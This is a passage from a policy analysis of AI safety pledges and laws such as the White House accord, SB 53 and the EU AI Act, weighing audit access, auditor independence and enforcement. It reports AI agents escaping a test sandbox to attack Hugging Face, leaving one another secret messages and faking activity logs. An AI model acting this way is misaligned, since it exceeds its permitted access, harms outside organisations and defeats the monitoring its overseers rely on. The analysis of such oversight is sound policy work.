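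Wheeler's main objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The standards due in January could resolve this objection if they are demanding and every company adopts the same ones. However, the published commitment is to minimum *internal* standards, which suggests that each company will write its own.

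The accord does better on scope, because the signatories promised controls during training as well as deployment. That gives an auditor grounds to examine unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing only the products a company sells, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were experimental, so an audit of OpenAI's products alone might have missed the problem.

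### Access to the company

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can't say much about the rest. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole organisation. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

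The two upper levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Even a good audit in early 2027 will therefore be unable to rule out that a determined company has fooled its auditor. It could still catch carelessness, which is probably more common than elaborate fraud.

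The accord does not mention access for outside auditors, though some signatories' leaders have supported it elsewhere. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for outside teams with "employee-like access" who could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI has backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

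Companies reasonably worry about leaks, since an auditor with full access could expose any of their confidential information. Other industries manage this risk by, for example, letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Auditors also need continuing access, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks when a company changes its model or the software around it. If a developer replaces its main model every two months, an annual test describes the current model for only about two months of the year. A company's decision-making procedures change more slowly, so auditors can review them less often. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic reviews with automatic monitoring and new checks after a major release or serious incident.

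### Independence from the client

A company that hires an auditor can usually decide whether to hire it again. TRUSTe's clients paid for their privacy seals, and TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on these audits. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent engineers measured again and found that 59% did. The economists assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that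 was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The same result may be harder to get for AI, because two experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, while an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney a second time. But the source of the problem is the same. The accord uses "independent" without defining it, and nothing in it stops a company from choosing, paying and instructing its auditor.

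Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and a customer might not see the difference. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then audits them. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, document how they handle conflicts and submit to outside review of their own work. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from such rules, though they would also restrict it.

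Letting a company choose its auditor can undermine the auditor's independence, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose each of five firms has a 30% chance of approving a weak set of controls. A company that could sound out all five would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that approved. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this, along with waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

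An independent auditor is useless without the right skills, and few firms have all of them. The accord lets a company hire an "auditor or evaluator", but the two do different work. An evaluator might try to make a model help with a cyberattack, while an auditor might check whether staff followed the company's rules after a similar test. Desai argues that a full assessment needs both. A new service from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC combines a conventional security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

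### A published result

The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Mark Zuckerberg made the same point at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to show the report to anyone else. Outsiders would know that an audit had taken place but not whether the company had passed.

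Publishing a full audit report might help hackers or competitors, so Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a shortened version and sending the complete text to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. The shortened version could still be useful if it named the auditor and stated what the audit examined, what it left out and whether it found serious problems. Desai particularly stresses omissions, because readers may mistake approval of a few controls for approval of the whole system.

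Publishing audits gives a company more reason to choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope, because a bad report could appear in the newspapers or in a lawsuit. The nuclear industry's institute shared its findings with its members and, when necessary, with the regulator, and it seems to have worked well. So an audit doesn't necessarily have to be public if an official with the power to act can read it, but the accord provides for neither publication nor access by such an official.

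### Someone who acts on a bad result

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults and clarity about who is responsible for what. Otherwise, she warned, evaluations could become a box-ticking exercise. She said finance and aviation had shown the limits of outside assessment.

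Under the accord, the board committee has to make sure the company fixes any problems. Directors can do this if they are willing to confront the chief executive, but they also have a duty to shareholders, and a delayed release is expensive. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so directors would struggle to overrule him.

The White House task force could press a company that missed a deadline. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. The FTC could act if a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but its case would be much weaker if the company had hired one and ignored the findings.

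Customers and insurers could also act. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI systems require audits of those systems and contractually require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. A company that failed an audit might then lose sales or pay higher premiums, even if no one enforced the accord itself.

### The case for starting loosely

Supporters of the accord, such as Londono at the Cato Institute, can fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. A detailed standard written in 2026 might force companies to pay for tests that soon become useless. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord aims to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

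Several signatories described the accord as unfinished. Amodei called it "a start", Basu reported, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not "the only thing we will ever do", according to Duball. The December dates support this view, since the companies made their promises more exact within ten weeks and without a new law. Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed more satisfied with the accord, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

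Uncertainty about methods is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but it doesn't justify leaving out simpler requirements. A company could name its auditor, disclose what it pays, promise a public summary and set a date for the first report without any advance in AI testing. The accord's weakness is therefore partly a choice, and the companies could correct it at one of their regular meetings.

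Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, raised the more basic question of whether the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" when models had already hacked into outside systems and the consequences would become more serious as models improved. Better audits would answer part of this objection, since the public would no longer have to take the companies' word for everything, but they would not help if a company ignored an unfavorable report.

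### The Paris Call

A second pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, has a different mix of strengths. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

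The promise to test is weaker than the White House one because a company can say testing was not appropriate in a particular case. The promise to share alerts fills a gap in the accord, which gives nobody outside the company a right to hear about a problem. An alert about an agent that had escaped from a test could help another developer prevent the same accident and give governments something to ask about. But an alert would still depend on the company noticing the incident and admitting it was serious.

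OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, so they have promised to hire auditors and to share alerts. An auditor could help check the second promise by comparing a company's internal incident log with the alerts it sent.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report from September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could write one standard for every company and employ testers who do not depend on a single client.

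FINRA has more power than the phrase "self-regulation" suggests. By law, almost every brokerage that deals with the public has to join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and expulsion generally puts a brokerage out of that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and oversees its work. A voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's tests and committees, but it would lack FINRA's main source of power because developers would not have to belong. X lost almost nothing when the Australian disinformation scheme expelled it, and an AI developer might lose as little.

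Elon Musk has suggested that leading developers, including some Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills to find faults and a motive to look hard for them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate faults, or to go easy on one another to avoid harsh treatment in return, and companies would be reluctant to show competitors the confidential details a thorough test requires.

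Brundage and colleagues would instead supervise the auditors through an "auditor of auditors" similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. The new body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. This would address the accord's failure to define independence, but losing accreditation would hurt an auditor only if companies had to use accredited ones, and the accord lets its signatories hire whomever they like. Illinois, by contrast, will require the largest developers to have independent audits every year from 2028.

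## What happens when a pledge is turned into law?

Illinois can insist on audits because its legislature passed a law. Other governments have also given AI pledges legal force, or something close to it, in four ways. Some have passed statutes that make companies write safety promises and keep them. The European Union attached a voluntary code to a statute. President Joe Biden issued an executive order, and the Trump administration backed a voluntary arrangement with powers it already had for other purposes. Each method gave an outside authority some power over companies that had answered only to themselves. But the most demanding promise, to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, largely disappeared from the American laws. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of the new rules.

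### Statutes that hold companies to their own frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including risk thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights. The law does not set how strict that approach must be, but a company must follow any practice it publishes, which the law firm Davis Polk calls an additional source of compliance risk.

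SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. This fills a gap in the FTC's deception authority, because California does not have to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers. The law exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

A company can be penalized for breaking its framework, lying about it or failing to file a required report, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). The state attorney general enforces the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a first violation.

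The state also gets information that trackers never had. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report violations. But it exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from California's public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot use them to check a company's claims.

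Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

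### A voluntary code attached to a statute

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the code of practice explains in much more detail how a company can meet them.

The Act applies to a company even if it refuses to sign the code. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to show the European Commission that they meet their legal duties, and without the code they have to work out how. The Commission can also investigate companies that sign, but it has to take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

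This makes the code harder to abandon than most pledges, because a developer that left it would still face the same regulator and fines.

### An executive order

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training the largest models had to tell the government about the training, the security of the model weights and the results of red-team tests. The companies had already promised the White House that they would run such tests and protect their weights, but they had not promised to send officials regular reports.

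An order is much faster than a statute because it doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it is also much easier to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

Part of the order survived in California's SB 53. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and SB 53 uses the same threshold, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out.

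### A voluntary arrangement with force behind it

In June 2026 Trump issued his own order, calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

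A company that has watched a rival lose its best models for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate, probably stronger than a $1 million fine. But the arrangement is a poor way to hold companies to a promise, because outsiders don't know what the companies have to do. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating companies equally, or whether a company in trouble broke its promise or only annoyed the government.

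### One Seoul promise in three texts

The table compares the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky with the closest clauses in SB 53 and the EU code.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the risk is too high** | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do what the company's own framework says | Do not go ahead until the risk is acceptable |
| **Stages covered** | Development and deployment | Deployment and extensive internal use | Development, sale and use |
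| **Who sets the limit** | The company | The company | The company, which must justify it to the Commission |
| **Who is covered** | Companies that signed | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that signed, though the Act also binds those that didn't |
| **Who judges** | Nobody | California's attorney general | The European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

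SB 53 does not include the pledge's promise to stop. The closest clause requires a company to describe in its framework how it reviews test results and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". A company could write that its chief executive will read the results and then decide. It would then be following its framework even if the chief executive released a model with alarming results. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the RAISE Act left it out.

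SB 53 enforces a promise to stop if a company chooses to put one in its framework. But the company can later remove the promise, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently remove the promise, release the model the next day and publish the justification four weeks later.

The EU code kept the promise and made it more exact by requiring signatories to define acceptable risk in advance and show the Commission their reasoning. But the public gets less than it did under the Seoul text. The Commission receives the full framework, while the company has to publish only a summary, and only where this would help assess or reduce the risks.

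The European rules also cover models trained with less computation. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the stricter European duties but outside SB 53. Neither law depends on where a company has its headquarters. In *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the state to try to enforce SB 53 against any developer that sells AI products there.

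SB 53 is stricter than the Seoul text about publishing test results. A large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators took part, no later than the day it deploys a new model. A model counts as deployed once the company makes it available for use by others, other than people who are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. Under SB 53, Google probably could not have waited three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a model card, as it did in 2025.

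For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty for a single violation of SB 53 equals about 26 minutes' revenue. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. In the earlier inequality, F is still small in California unless a court counts many violations. A developer that expected to lose weeks of sales by holding back a model might decide to pay the fine.

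### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Within six weeks, a watchdog called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating the law. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

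OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of a model's independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

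If The Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI's sincerity might not be a complete defence, because the good-faith exception covers what a company says about its compliance but not the duty to comply. But the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that an unclear sentence had only one reasonable meaning, which gives companies that want to avoid liability a reason to write unclear sentences.

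Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public.

### An attack the company did not have to report

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was more serious and exposed a gap in the law itself. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. In August, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

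The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model, which count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is catastrophic harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

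According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that interpretation is open to doubt. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California would still have had to show that this behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which seems at least arguable.

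OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. It also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on condition that they did not examine how well its safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A company can break SB 53 without having an incident to report, because its framework must also cover risks from models it uses internally. Some experts thought OpenAI's models had reached "critical", the highest level in its framework. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not reach that level, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked.

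Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He also said his team was looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). When he sued OpenAI in November, the front page of the complaint named the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws give him an advantage because a court can use them to order a company to change how it works, while SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines.

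The complaint also shows how much the state still depends on a company's cooperation. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. A broader reporting rule would have given the state at least a basic account of each one without a subpoena.

### The first test of the AI Act

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these requests as the first test of the rules.

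Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The European Commission had asked whether the attacks affected any organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act's exemption for research is the main legal difficulty. Both companies were testing models internally when the attacks happened, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission might answer that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. It may have a better argument about OpenAI, which said publicly that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release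 model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, it would be harder to treat the whole episode as research on an unreleased product.

By signing the EU code, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to manage risk throughout a model's development. This voluntary promise may cover conduct that the law does not. But the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act, so if the research exemption applies, that part of the code is no easier to enforce than the Seoul commitments.

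### Did the pledges lead to the laws?

California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. It therefore concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, and based the law's requirements on what developers were already doing voluntarily.

SB 53 clearly borrows from the Seoul text. Both call for a published framework covering thresholds, mitigations, internal governance and outside assessment. Companies had already written such documents, so the law added little burden, which probably made it easier to pass. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final vote.

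But the push for a law began before the Seoul commitments. State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to match, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors and no AI company.

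The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first White House commitments, so the pledges and the companies' frameworks could have influenced only the later parts of the EU's rules, especially the code's safety chapter. That chapter requires the kind of framework that companies had promised in Seoul.

Companies also used voluntary commitments to argue for lighter laws. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An annotated copy of the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, calls SB 53 the letter's "clear subtext". California did not accept the proposal, though the final law lets the state recognise an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

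After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its position on SB 53, a law it had once fought, and in August 2026 it asked California to make the law tougher (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That motive is plausible too, because a large company with a compliance department can afford new rules more easily than a small rival can.

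### Did the pledges delay legislation?

Some critics think pledges delayed the laws by giving governments an excuse to wait, as the theory of pre-emption predicts. There is some support for this in Britain. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry said the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

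The pledges are harder to blame for the delay in California. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that its concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". The companies' pledges may have made it easier for opponents to take these positions, but opponents did not give the pledges as their reason.

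The veto did real harm if SB 1047 would have worked. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought state policy forward by about two years, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets. Khanna wants a federal regulator instead.

On this evidence, the pledges probably influenced the content of the laws more than their timing. SB 53 became law sixteen months after the Seoul summit, which is quick for a new kind of regulation. But it was close to what companies had already volunteered to do, and the parts of SB 1047 that went further, such as compulsory audits, did not become law in California.

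### Does a law freeze immature practice?

Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, so a law based on the methods of 2025 could soon be out of date. The definition of a critical safety incident in the law Newsom signed supports this worry. The legislature wrote the definition with deaths and catastrophes in mind, and about ten months after the signing, an attack by hundreds of agents on another company did not meet it.

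Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law leaves the technical methods to each company, which must review its framework every year. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated". From 2027, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to keep the law focused on the most advanced developers. However, those recommendations concern which models and companies the law covers, not which incidents they must report, and the legislature would have to act on them.

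The EU can revise its code without amending the AI Act, which makes the code easier to keep current. But officials and companies can also weaken it without a vote in the European Parliament.

The Seoul companies that published nothing for 17 months showed that a pledge can be just as slow to change. The Hugging Face attack therefore seems a better argument for broad definitions than for relying on voluntary promises.

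### Does a law invite weaker frameworks?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a company's framework requires 20 specific tests for each release, and the company releases ten models a year. If a court counted every missed test as a violation, the company could face up to $200 million in penalties. A company that promised only "appropriate testing" would risk far less, because the attorney general would struggle to prove that any particular test was necessary. The largest internet platforms similarly cut their commitments on disinformation before audits began.

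Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises non-binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets the company try stricter ideas without risking a fine if they don't work, but it also means that breaking the better-known policy would not necessarily break the law.

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the floor SB 53 sets as very low. In his view, a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. Even so, four of the original Seoul signatories had not done that much by late 2025, and the law also requires a company that weakens its plan to publish its reasons. Legislators could raise the floor by specifying some of what a plan must contain, as the EU code does, or by requiring an outside auditor to say whether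 the plan is adequate.

OpenAI will provide an early test. According to The Next Web, it was rewriting its safety rules after the July attack. If it makes a material change to the framework that California enforces, it must publish the new text within 30 days. Readers can then see whether it has clarified the sentence it called ambiguous in February or removed the safeguards altogether.
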